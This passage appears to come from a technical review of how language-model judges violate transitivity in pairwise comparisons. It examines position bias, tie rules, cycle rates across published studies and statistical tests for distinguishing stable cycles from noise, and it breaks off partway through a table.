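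The next table shows which patterns a judge with one reward per answer can produce under the tie rule, if its verdicts contain no random noise and its position bias is additive.

| Pattern | Constant position effect | Position effect that varies between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Intransitive tie: A ties with B, B ties with C, A beats C | possible | possible |
| Mixed triad: A beats B, B beats C, A ties with C | impossible | possible |
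| Cycle: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | impossible | impossible |

If the position effect is the same for every pair and A beats B and B beats C, then A's reward is more than two thresholds above C's, so A must beat C. If the effect is much larger for A against C than for the other pairs, A and C can tie. But an answer that wins in both orders always has the higher reward, so a cycle cannot occur whether or not the effect is constant. Intransitive ties are therefore no evidence against a latent reward, while cycles are strong evidence against one once noise is ruled out.

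### One consistent judge under different measures

Changing the unit of counting can move a single judge's rate from 0% to 100%. Suppose a judge gives seven answers rewards of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and its position effect is 1.5. Neighbouring answers tie and the better answer wins every other pair, so the judge's labels form a semiorder.

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Triads that are cycles | 0 of 35 | 0% |
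| Triads with an intransitive tie | 5 of 35 | 14% |
| Sets of four answers with at least one violation | 16 of 35 | 46% |
| Sets of five answers with at least one violation | 18 of 21 | 86% |
| Answers connected in both directions through wins and ties | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Prompts with at least one violation | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Only three consecutively ranked answers form an intransitive tie, so few triads contain one. Larger sets are more likely to include three such answers. The ties also form a chain from the worst answer to the best, so all seven answers are in one group.

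*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses another measure, the smallest number of preferences that would have to change to produce a ranking, possibly with ties. For this judge, 3 of the 21 preferences would have to change, and one way to do this is to turn every second tie into a win. This measure also requires ties to be transitive, so it penalises a judge that has a latent reward and a threshold.

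These rates do not always rise with position bias. If the position effect were 0.5, every pair would have a winner and every rate would be zero. If it were 7, every pair would tie and every rate would again be zero, even though the labels would contain no information about the answers.

### Answers connected through ties

The highest rates come from the graph measure that Yu and colleagues used, in which a tie is drawn as arrows in both directions. A group of three or more answers counts as non-transitive if every answer can reach every other by following arrows, unless all pairs in the group tie.

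This rule counts the threshold example as a violation. The win of A over C connects A to C, and the ties with B connect C back to A, so all three answers are in one group. The exception does not apply because A and C do not tie. The rate is 100% for a judge with one reward per answer.

The average of 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max therefore does not show how many answers lie in a cycle of clear preferences. The model's rates ranged from 63.68% to 75.36% across five datasets. When Yu and colleagues let the judge declare ties itself, the average rose to 76.6%, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 90.71% on one dataset.

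They offer two explanations for non-transitive preferences. One is that a judge cannot distinguish answers whose difference in quality is too small, much as people cannot distinguish neighbouring shades between yellow and orange, and that such comparisons can add up to a cycle. A fixed threshold cannot do this alone, since it produces only intransitive ties. The other explanation is that the judge weighs several criteria. Suppose it prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of rigour, vividness and richness:

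| Answer | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on rigour and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness. This is a real cycle, and it would remain after the order swap.

Yu and colleagues also tried to make judges more consistent by filtering their training data. Within each non-transitive group, they ranked the answers by wins, counting a tie as a win for both, and removed the verdicts that disagreed with the ranking. About 80% of the data remained. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either the full or the filtered verdicts of Qwen2.5-Max. Averaged over all combinations of training and test datasets, the non-transitive share was 64.28% with the full data and 50.50% with the filtered data.

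Having less data does not explain the fall. When each model was tested on the same kind of instructions it had been trained on, the averages were 59.9% with full data, 60.1% after 20% was removed at random, and 46.7% after filtering.

However, the fall may reflect weaker position bias rather than fewer cycles. When the verdicts from the two orders conflict, both favour the same position, and the filter removes at least one of them for every such pair within a group. In the threshold example, it removes both verdicts on A against B, which have equal numbers of wins, and the verdict for C over B. A model trained on the filtered data sees fewer verdicts that depend on position, so it should change its own verdict less often when the order is swapped. This would produce fewer ties and smaller groups even if the number of cycles stayed the same.

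Greater consistency also brought little improvement in accuracy. Agreement with human preferences rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Adding probabilities instead of declaring ties

Changing only how the verdicts from the two orders are combined can remove most violations. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this on answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard questions. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could choose either answer or declare a tie. The baseline method recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different outcomes.

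The alternative adds each outcome's probabilities across the two orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.55 to A winning, 0.35 to B winning and 0.10 to a tie in one order, and 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15 in the other. The verdicts conflict, so the baseline records a tie. The totals are 0.85 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.25 for a tie, so the alternative records a narrow win for B.

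The table gives the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one violation. Violations include cycles, mixed triads and intransitive ties.

| Judge | Four answers, tie rule | Four answers, added probabilities | Five answers, tie rule | Five answers, added probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.42% | 8.07% | 54.69% | 17.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.26% | 3.79% | 37.03% | 8.46% |
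| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.23% | 1.94% | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 11.70% | 2.83% | 24.33% | 6.01% |

A threshold created by position bias would produce this kind of fall, because adding the probabilities recovers preferences that the tie rule discards. Wang and colleagues trace most of the baseline violations to ties. Brocai and Becker (2026), describing these results in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, put that share at 85–90%. The true share of violations involving a tie may be even higher, because *TrustJudge* counts mixed triads as cycles.

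Some of the conflicts between orders may also be noise. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt.

Adding the probabilities raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reference preferences from 78.67% to 81.51%, but partly because a tie counts as an error whenever the reference has a winner, as it does in Soumik's tests.

A second method in the paper takes the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, meaning the judge model finds the text less surprising. It lowered GPT-4o's violation rate for sets of four to 4.48%. But if a judge always picked the first answer, this method would still find a winner for every pair, based only on perplexity. A lower violation rate therefore does not always mean better judgment.

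The rates in the table look high partly because they are percentages of sets rather than triples. In a separate test on factuality, coherence and helpfulness, Llama-3.1-70B had violations in 18.29% of triples and 44.65% of sets of four, so an affected set contained about 1.6 affected triples on average. If the same ratio holds for GPT-4o in the main test, violations in 11.70% of sets would mean violations in about 5% of triples.

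### Cycles and ties counted separately

In the newest measurements, Brocai and Becker separated the three patterns and found no cycles. They tested six small judges, including two OpenAI models from 2026, on 200 school texts and 200 student essays. They had the judges pick the easier text or the better essay from each pair in both orders, and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. The table gives the share of triads with each pattern.

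| Judge | Material | Same winner in both orders | Cycles | Mixed triads | Intransitive ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | school texts | 78% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | essays | 79% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | school texts | 80% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | essays | 73% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | school texts | 22% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.2% |
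| Gemma 3 4B | essays | 34% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 29.3% |

The other three judges had no cycles either, and at most 0.9% mixed triads.

Gemma 3 4B behaves much like the judge in the threshold example. On the school texts, it changed its verdict on 78% of pairs when the order was swapped, nearly always favouring the text shown first. If each pair had tied with probability 0.78 and otherwise had a random winner, about 40% of triads would contain an intransitive tie, 6% would be mixed and 0.3% would be cycles. There were no mixed triads, so the preferences that stayed the same after the swap fit a common order much better than random verdicts would.

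GPT-5.4 nano's 4.9% rate of mixed triads on essays does not fit a constant threshold. Its position effect may vary between pairs, or its verdicts may vary between calls, since the OpenAI models did not offer fully repeatable output.

Judges with no observed cycles may still produce some. The smallest nonzero rates are 0.4%, which would be one triad in about 250. If each test had roughly that many triads, finding no cycles would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2% for a given judge.

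Brocai and Becker also argue that the total rate of violations poorly predicts how well a judge ranks texts. On the school texts, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.68 for Gemma 3 4B, although Gemma had more than twice as many violations. Across all 12 combinations of judge and material, the rate of violations had a correlation of −0.61 with ranking accuracy, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Consistency on texts that humans ranked far apart predicted ranking accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.90. Twelve combinations are too few to dismiss the weaker correlation, but the result makes sense if most violations are ties between texts of similar quality.

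In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers that contained advertising, and reversing the order of the answers changed an average of 31.40% of their verdicts, and 24.36% for the most stable judge. Counting all these changes as ties would create many opportunities for intransitive ties. The language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested in 2026 changed far fewer verdicts, so the same rule would produce far fewer ties.

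### Forced choices without an order swap

When the judge has to pick a winner and sees each pair in only one order, ties cannot occur. Every transitivity violation is then a cycle, but position bias may have caused it.

Gupta and Kumar used this design for news summaries, with judges that had to answer "A" or "B". Cycles made up 0.8% to 4.1% of triads, depending on the judge and the criterion, and 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle. On fluency, for example, Llama-3.1-70B had cycles in 3.3% of triads and 66.7% of articles.

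The paper does not mention an order swap, and its total of 40,320 calls leaves no room for a full one:

4 judges × 4 criteria × 30 articles × 28 pairs × 3 repeats = 40,320.

Asking three times in each order would have taken 80,640 calls. The repeats can reduce random variation, but they cannot cancel a position effect.

Gupta and Kumar also wrongly state that the median article has no cycles for any judge. Their table gives a median of 1.8% on coherence for both Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-3.1. The median also can't be zero for Llama-3.1-70B on fluency, because two thirds of the articles have at least one cycle.

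The highest cycle rates in these papers are for judgments of long answers to complex questions. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of the triples they tested for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. They asked about each pair three times at temperature zero and took the majority verdict. They describe the order swap only as a test of position bias, separate from the transitivity test.

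In that separate test, swapping the answers changed accuracy by +0.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, −1.7 for Llama-4-Scout and −2.0 for Gemini-2.5-flash. The two judges with more cycles also had larger changes in accuracy, which would be consistent with position bias causing the cycles. But accuracy is a weak measure of position bias, because verdicts that change from right to wrong can cancel those that change from wrong to right.

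The choice of denominator may also raise these rates. If the same answer wins the first two comparisons, the triple is transitive whatever the third verdict is, and Jahan and colleagues label it "not testable". If they left these triples out of the total, as the label suggests, a judge that chose at random would have a cycle rate of 33% instead of the usual 25%.

### Published rates side by side

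The table lists examples from each paper. "Any violation" includes intransitive ties and mixed triads as well as cycles.

| Source | Judge | Task | Both orders | Rule for ties | Unit counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brocai and Becker | GPT-5.4 mini | readability of school texts | yes | conflict becomes a tie | triads that are cycles | 0.0% |
| Brocai and Becker | GPT-5.4 mini | readability of school texts | yes | conflict becomes a tie | triads with any violation | 9.9% |
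| Gupta and Kumar | Llama-3.1-70B | fluency of news summaries | no | no ties | triads that are cycles | 3.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Llama-3.1-70B | fluency of news summaries | no | no ties | articles with a cycle | 66.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | long answers to questions | none described | none described | tested triples that are cycles | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | long answers to questions | none described | none described | tested triples that are cycles | 12.2% |
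| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | long answers to questions | none described | none described | tested triples that are cycles | 15.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | chat answers | yes | conflict becomes a tie | sets of four with any violation | 11.70% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | chat answers | yes | most probable outcome over both orders | sets of four with any violation | 2.83% |
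| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | three separate criteria | yes | conflict becomes a tie | triples with any violation | 18.29% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | AlpacaEval answers | yes | conflict becomes a two-way arrow | answers in a non-transitive group | 67.96% |

The two rates near 67% measure different things. One is the share of articles with at least one cycle in forced choices, and the other is the share of answers connected through wins and ties. GPT-4o's 11.70% also doesn't show that it is less consistent than its 4.7% suggests, because the higher figure includes ties and a set of four contains four triples.

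When only cycles are counted, the rates after an order swap are much closer together: 0.0% of triads for all six judges in Brocai and Becker's tests, and 0.2% to 3% of instructions in the AlpacaEval experiment. Both sets of tests used small or old judges, and neither shows how many of the cycles would recur if the judge compared the same answers again.

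## Telling a stable cycle from sampling noise

One cycle is weak evidence against a latent reward, because a judge with consistent rewards can also produce cycles by chance. To show that a cycle is stable, an experimenter has to ask the judge about each pair many times and compare the results with those expected from a transitive judge. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) did this for seven language models and rejected the hypothesis of a single noisy reward on almost every task. However, position bias and differences in noise between items could explain part of that result.

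### Cycles from a consistent judge

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with p(AB) = p(BC) = 0.55. The product rule then makes p(AC) about 0.60. If the experimenter collects one verdict per pair, the probability of a cycle in either direction is

0.55 × 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.60 ≈ 0.24.

A second judge has a genuine cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.55. One verdict per pair produces a cycle 26% of the time, so single verdicts barely distinguish the two judges. The next table shows how often each judge's majority verdicts form a cycle as the number of verdicts per pair increases, assuming neither judge has position bias.

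| Verdicts per pair | Bradley–Terry judge | Judge with a genuine cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 26% |
| 11 | 20% | 30% |
| 101 | 4% | 60% |
| 301 | 0.2% | 88% |

Eleven verdicts per pair are still far too few for preferences this weak. Stronger preferences need fewer repeats and produce fewer chance cycles. If p(AB) and p(BC) are both 0.9, single verdicts from a Bradley–Terry judge form a cycle only 2% of the time.

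Noise alone makes cycles more common among answers of similar quality. The AlpacaEval experiment found this pattern, but the pattern does not show that a judge has conflicting criteria.

### Why repeating at temperature zero does not help

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most probable next token. If a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.52, it answers A every time, unless small numerical differences between calls change the result. Repeating the call a hundred times and getting the same verdict therefore adds no information, and it makes a preference of 0.52 look like a preference of 1.

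If a judge gives its verdict before any explanation, a cycle at temperature zero is not sampling noise, because in each of the three prompts the judge picks the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. But each of these probabilities may be so close to one half that a small change in wording would reverse the preference. The cycle may also come from position bias, since each prompt shows the answers in only one order.

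When a judge writes an explanation before its verdict, temperature zero fixes a single explanation, and the verdict follows from it. If 60% of sampled explanations would favour A but the fixed one favours B, repeated calls will keep returning B. Jahan and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts at temperature zero in their test on long answers, but this does little to rule out cycles caused by unrepresentative explanations.

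Experimenters can sample verdicts at a normal temperature, with half the calls in each answer order. If the judge gives its verdict before any reasoning, they can read the token probabilities directly, which removes sampling noise for a given prompt. They can then vary the prompt's wording to see whether the preference depends on it.

Probabilities also show which verdicts are more likely to change when the order is reversed. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports this for JEV, an AI judge that attaches a probability to each choice. Reversing the order of two statements changed the winner in 11% of pairs where JEV had given its choice a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, in 1.4% of pairs between 0.7 and 0.85, and in none of the 12,103 pairs above 0.95.

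### Tests of transitivity

Comparing the share of intransitive triads with the 25% expected from coin flips shows only whether the judge is guessing. To find out whether the cycles are more than noise, experimenters have to compare that share with the share expected from a transitive judge that makes random errors.

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne developed a likelihood-ratio test for weak stochastic transitivity. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, describes it as one of several tests that take transitivity as the null hypothesis, the assumption that is kept unless the data contradict it. The experimenter finds the pairwise probabilities that best fit the verdicts, first without restriction and then among transitive probabilities only, and rejects transitivity if the restriction makes the fit much worse.

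For three answers chosen in advance, a simple test requires each of the cycle's three majorities to be significant by itself. At the 5% level, each majority needs at least 15 of 20 verdicts, or 59 of 100. If the experimenter searches many triples for the most convincing cycle, the threshold has to be stricter. Fifty answers form 19,600 triples, so some will look cyclic by chance.

These tests easily miss real cycles. Suppose each answer in a three-answer cycle beats the next with probability 0.6, and the experimenter collects 20 verdicts per pair, as Tversky did with gambles. The chance that all three majorities reach at least 15 of 20 is about 0.2%. As Toyoda points out, failing to reject transitivity is therefore not evidence that it holds.

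Toyoda reverses the roles and takes as the null hypothesis that at least one triple violates weak stochastic transitivity. The test measures how far each triple's verdicts are from the nearest violation and uses the smallest distance. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C in exactly 60% of verdicts each, the experimenter needs about 105 verdicts per pair to confirm transitivity at the 5% level. At 55%, the number rises to about 420.

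Toyoda proves that adding answers does not raise the rate of false confirmations, but it does make confirmation harder because every triple has to be clear. A set containing three equally good answers would almost never pass, even if the judge had a reward for each.

Regenwetter and colleagues use the triangle inequality to test a different null hypothesis, that choices come from a mixture of orderings. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied this test to people choosing between five items, with 15 choices per pair. With so few choices, observed rates can break the inequality by chance. If the true values of p(AB), p(BC) and p(CA) are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their sum is 1.9, within the limit of 2, but the observed sum would exceed 2 about a quarter of the time. The study therefore checked apparent violations with a statistical program,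 QTEST.

An index of intransitivity cannot distinguish a stable cycle from sampling noise without a model of random choice. In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised another team's article, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, for classifying people by an index that lacked such a model. They reclassified the participants using weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of orderings. The same criticism applies to papers that report a judge's share of intransitive triads but not the share that a noisy but consistent judge would produce.

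The strictest null hypothesis is that every preference is a difference between two rewards. A lack-of-fit test finds the best-fitting rewards and checks whether the remaining error is larger than noise would explain. For three answers, it checks whether the log-odds around the loop sum to zero. In the running example, the preferences are 0.9 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C, which give a loop sum of 1.76. About 25 verdicts per pair would usually be enough to put that sum two standard errors from zero. The test would then reject the Bradley–Terry model, although these preferences contain no cycle.

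*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) shows that preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle. It combines a transitive pattern, in which A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1 and A leads C by 2, with a cyclic pattern, in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by β. The combined preferences violate strong stochastic transitivity when β exceeds 0.5 but form a cycle only when β exceeds 2. With β = 1 and the leads read as log-odds, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.88, but A beats C with probability only 0.73.

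Singh and Davidov's method assumes real-valued comparisons with the same error variance for every pair. Ordinary verdicts do not meet this assumption, because the variance of a win rate depends on the win rate itself.

JEV's preferences show the same gap, satisfying weak stochastic transitivity in 98.4% of 11,841 ordered triples but strong stochastic transitivity in only 80.2%. In a complete comparison of 80 responses, 639 of 82,160 triads (0.8%) were cycles. A test can therefore reject strong stochastic transitivity mostly because of triples that have a clear ranking.

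### Seven language models on four tasks

Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models chose between every pair in four sets of 50 items:

- US cities, choosing the one with the larger population
- radioactive isotopes, choosing the one with the longer half-life
- jokes, choosing the funnier one
- people in the path of a runaway car, choosing the one to sacrifice, from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars

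Each set has 1,225 pairs. The models were given every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, and answered several times at their default temperature. The items were labelled with random letters.

Chawla and colleagues use the strong-transitivity deficit, averaged over all triples, as their measure. For each triple, they rank the items by their average win rate against all the others. If the ranking is A, B, C, the deficit is how far p(AC) falls below the larger of p(AB) and p(BC), or zero if it does not. The running example has a deficit of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

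Noise always raises this average because only shortfalls count toward it. To estimate how much of the deficit is due to noise, Chawla and colleagues fit a curve that predicts each pair's win probability from the gap between the two items' average win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as it never decreases and passes through one half at a gap of zero. They use it to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of verdicts per pair as the real data, then compare the simulated deficits with the real one.

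With all wordings and both orders pooled, the real deficit was significantly larger in nearly all combinations of model and task. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order to check whether pooling had caused the violations. Every reported test was significant at the 5% level.

The violations were often small. The real deficit exceeded the simulated average by a median, over the eight combinations of wording and order, of between 0.0002 (Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations) and 0.092 (OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas). In 18 of the 27 reported cases, the excess was below 0.04, or four percentage points. A test on thousands of triples can detect differences this small even if they hardly affect a ranking.

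Some violations are cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues do not report how common such cycles are. They also report conflicting rates of strong-transitivity violations. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on city populations, the rate is 42% in the appendix, while the dataset average in the main text is 5.7%.

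### What the rejection rules out

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices under any independent noise that is the same for every item. The conclusion is limited to equal noise because a model may know some items much better than others, and this alone can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

Suppose items A, B and C have fixed rewards of 2, 1 and 0.5. On each choice, the model adds normally distributed noise to the rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C, which might be an obscure isotope. A then beats B with probability 0.92, B beats C with probability 0.57, and A beats C with probability 0.69. The deficit is 0.92 − 0.69 = 0.23, even though the majority preferences rank the items correctly by reward.

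Using average win rates is another weakness. The gap in win rates cannot generally stand in for the gap in rewards, though Chawla and colleagues argue that it can if the rewards lie close together. Take 50 items that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards of 5, 4, 0.5 and −0.5 for four of them and 0 for the other 46. The item with reward 5 beats the item with reward 4 with probability 0.73, and the item with reward 0.5 beats the item with reward −0.5 equally often. But the gap in average win rates is 0.02 for the top pair and 0.24 for the other, because both top items beat nearly everything else. No single curve that converts win-rate gaps to probabilities can give both pairs their correct probability.

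The simulated datasets can therefore differ from those of a real Bradley–Terry judge, which could make the test reject too often or too rarely. Generating data from judges with known rewards and counting the false rejections would show whether it does. Chawla and colleagues report a simulation study of their mixture model, but not of this test.

A more serious problem with the fixed-order control is that it leaves the position effect in every verdict. The table shows the result when A, B and C have rewards 2.0, 1.5 and 0, being shown first adds 1 to the log-odds, and the list order is C, A, B.

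| Pair | Shown first | Probability in this order | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | A | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| B over C | C | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| A over C | C | 0.73 | 0.84 |

In the fixed order, A beats C less often than it beats B, which violates strong stochastic transitivity, but the averages satisfy it. Chawla and colleagues found such violations in every combination of wording and order, which is the pattern position bias would produce.

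They also define an order-symmetrized matrix of swap-averaged preferences but report no results for it. The pooled analysis is a close substitute because it includes both orders equally often, so its rejections suggest that some violations remain after averaging. A constant additive position effect cannot explain those violations, but an effect that varies between pairs could. The published table covers only the fixed-order tests, so the size of the remaining violations is unknown.

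Label bias could also produce stable cycles. The published procedure draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for all wordings and both orders. If each letter stays with its item, a model that prefers some letters to others will favour the same item in both orders. For equally good items, the draw of letters would then decide every pair, and about a quarter of the triples would be cyclic however often the experimenter repeated the question. Chawla and colleagues state that their results hold after controlling for label bias, but the appendix mentions a separate check for labels only as a possibility.

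None of the tasks involves comparing answers to a prompt. Choosing the funnier joke comes closest because it requires judging quality. City populations and half-lives have correct answers, so inconsistency there reflects gaps in knowledge.

### Fitting several orderings

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each component k has its own reward θ for every item. For each choice, the model draws a component with probability π(k), then picks item i over item j with probability

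α(k) / 2 + (1 − α(k)) σ(θ(i, k) − θ(j, k)).

The noise parameter α(k) is the probability that the model's choice is a coin flip, as it might be when the model avoids stating a preference.

A judge that mixes just two rankings can violate strong stochastic transitivity. If it uses the ranking A, B, C for 70% of its choices and C, A, B for the rest, A always beats B, but A and B each beat C only 70% of the time.

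The mixture can have up to five components. Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of components, which is 2 for two equal weights and about 1.4 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The next table gives the excess strong-transitivity deficit from the fixed-order tests, followed by the effective number of components. An asterisk marks a mixture whose fit did not converge well.

| Model | City populations | Half-lives | Jokes | Moral dilemmas |
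|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.017; 2.2 | 0.019; 2.0 | 0.012; 2.0 | 0.026; 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.017; 3.0 | 0.021; 4.1 | 0.024; 1.6* | 0.078; 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.024; 1.0 | 0.041; 1.0 | 0.028; 1.0 | 0.086; 1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.011; 1.0 | 0.031; 1.0 | 0.011; 3.1 | 0.033; 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.063; 4.9 | 0.077; 1.0 | 0.058; 3.5* | 0.092; 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.030; 3.0 | 0.055; 4.5 | 0.038; 1.9 | 0.039; 2.8* |
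| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.0002; 1.1 | not reported; 3.0* | 0.017; 1.0 | 0.086; 2.9 |

The two numbers do not match well. In eight cases the mixture has a single component, although the test rejected a single noisy reward. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives has one of the largest excess deficits in the table and only one component. If several orderings caused the violations, these cases should have more than one component.

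Position bias could explain this. The excess deficits come from verdicts in one order, while the mixture uses verdicts pooled over both orders. Violations caused by position bias would appear in the first analysis and largely disappear in the second.

Some of the larger component counts are also doubtful. In simulations, the fitting procedure recovered the components less accurately when there were five. Five is also the maximum allowed, so estimates such as 4.9 may only show that the mixture used nearly all the components available. Extra components could also help fit a single ranking whose probabilities do not follow the logistic curve, as happens when position bias is averaged out.

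Chawla and colleagues tested prediction by splitting the pairs into five groups and predicting the win rates in each from the other four, which guards against a complex model that memorises the data. The mixture matched or beat Bradley–Terry models with one component in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. The paper shows the gains in a chart but does not list them. They were small or absent on jokes and city populations, which the paper attributes to choices that are close to a single ordering. That explanation fits poorly with the table, where several models have two or more components on both tasks.

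The gains show that one set of Bradley–Terry rewards leaves out something predictable, but not that the missing part is a second ordering, because Chawla and colleagues did not test the mixture against models that allow cycles directly. Lee and Chen describe such models, including one that gives each item two numbers, a and b, and sets the log-odds of i over j to a(i)b(j) − b(i)a(j). If b is 1 for every item, this is the Bradley–Terry model. But if the pairs (a, b) are three evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, each item beats the next with probability 0.70. The three probabilities sum to 2.1, which no mixture of orderings can produce.

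Individual components can still be informative. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B's dominant component ranks it 41st of the 50 cities by population, but two others, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third. Chawla and colleagues call such patterns "structured confusion", whereas for moral dilemmas they interpret the components as different values. They acknowledge that they have not validated the components independently and that noise shared between comparisons could look like several orderings.

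### Stated payments and a single utility

Language models can also be inconsistent when they answer in dollars instead of choosing a winner. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one dollar value per item could explain the answers of six models. Each model read a short description of a person's preferences and estimated what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

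One type of question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other presented two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most $300 for hotel X and $200 for hotel Y, and the listed prices are $250 and $100. X is worth $50 more than it costs, and Y is worth $100 more, so the price of Y could rise by $50 before the person became indifferent. If the model answers $20 to the second type of question, no pair of dollar values fits all three answers.

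Ford and colleagues asked 300 such questions 15 times each. For each combination of item type and preference description, they found the dollar values that best fitted the average answers and measured the remaining error. To estimate how much error noise alone would cause, they shifted the answers to each question so that their average matched the fitted values exactly. They then drew random samples from the shifted answers and refitted the values, repeating both steps 2,000 times. This method preserves the spread of answers to each question, so the noise can differ between questions.

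After correction for multiple tests, a single set of dollar values failed in all nine combinations for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B, and in four for Qwen 3.6 27B. The remaining error averaged 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

Most of the inconsistency was between the two types of question. Depending on the model, answers to the two types differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%. As with JEV, the models were more consistent about which option was better than about how much better it was.

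The closest equivalent of a cycle test uses only questions about two offers. It checks whether the stated difference between A and C equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. The sum differed significantly from the stated difference in 6% to 69% of comparisons, and preferences clearly reversed in at most 4%. Qwen's 6% is about what chance would produce at the 5% significance level.

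The mismatch grew when Ford and colleagues divided a comparison into more steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, it rose from 8% of the listed price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. Noise accounts for some of this growth, because adding up more answers also adds up more random error. If every answer were equally noisy, the mismatch would grow by a factor of about 2.4. It actually grew by a factor of 4.4 for GPT-OSS 120B and 2.0 for GPT-5.5. The test used only four paths.

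A constant bias could explain part of the remaining growth. If every answer about two offers is $5 too high, a direct comparison is off by $5, but a sixteen-step path is off by $80. Asking each question in both directions and combining the answers would cancel this bias, much as the order swap cancels a constant position effect. Ford and colleagues asked each question in only one direction.

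## How averaging can hide or create cycles

The order-swap correction averages two sets of preferences, one from each display order. Averaging can create a cycle when both sets are transitive, or remove every cycle when both sets contain them. A transitivity test on the average can therefore give a different result from the same test on either order alone.

### Cycles that exist only in the average

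Suppose a judge uses three rankings of the answers A, B and C, each a third of the time: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Every verdict follows a consistent ranking, but overall the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. This majority cycle is known as the voting paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* traces the idea back to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

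Most combinations of rankings don't produce a majority cycle. With three random rankings of three answers, the chance is only 1 in 18. But the possibility is well known in psychology. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* uses the paradox to warn against averaging over people or test items that differ from one another. *Extracting preference relations from data* sorts preferences into clusters, each with a transitive preference at its centre.

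The order swap averages only two sets of preferences, which gives some protection against creating cycles. If the judge gives one written verdict per order, an answer wins on average only if it wins in both orders. Any cycle in the average must then be present in each order, so averaging two rankings can't create one. It can still create ties that don't fit a ranking. If the judge ranks the answers A, B, C in one order and C, A, B in the other, A beats B on average, but C ties with both.

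Averaging probabilities removes this protection, because a strong preference in one order can outweigh a weak one in the other. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of preferences, which could come from the two orders of a swap:

| Pair | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
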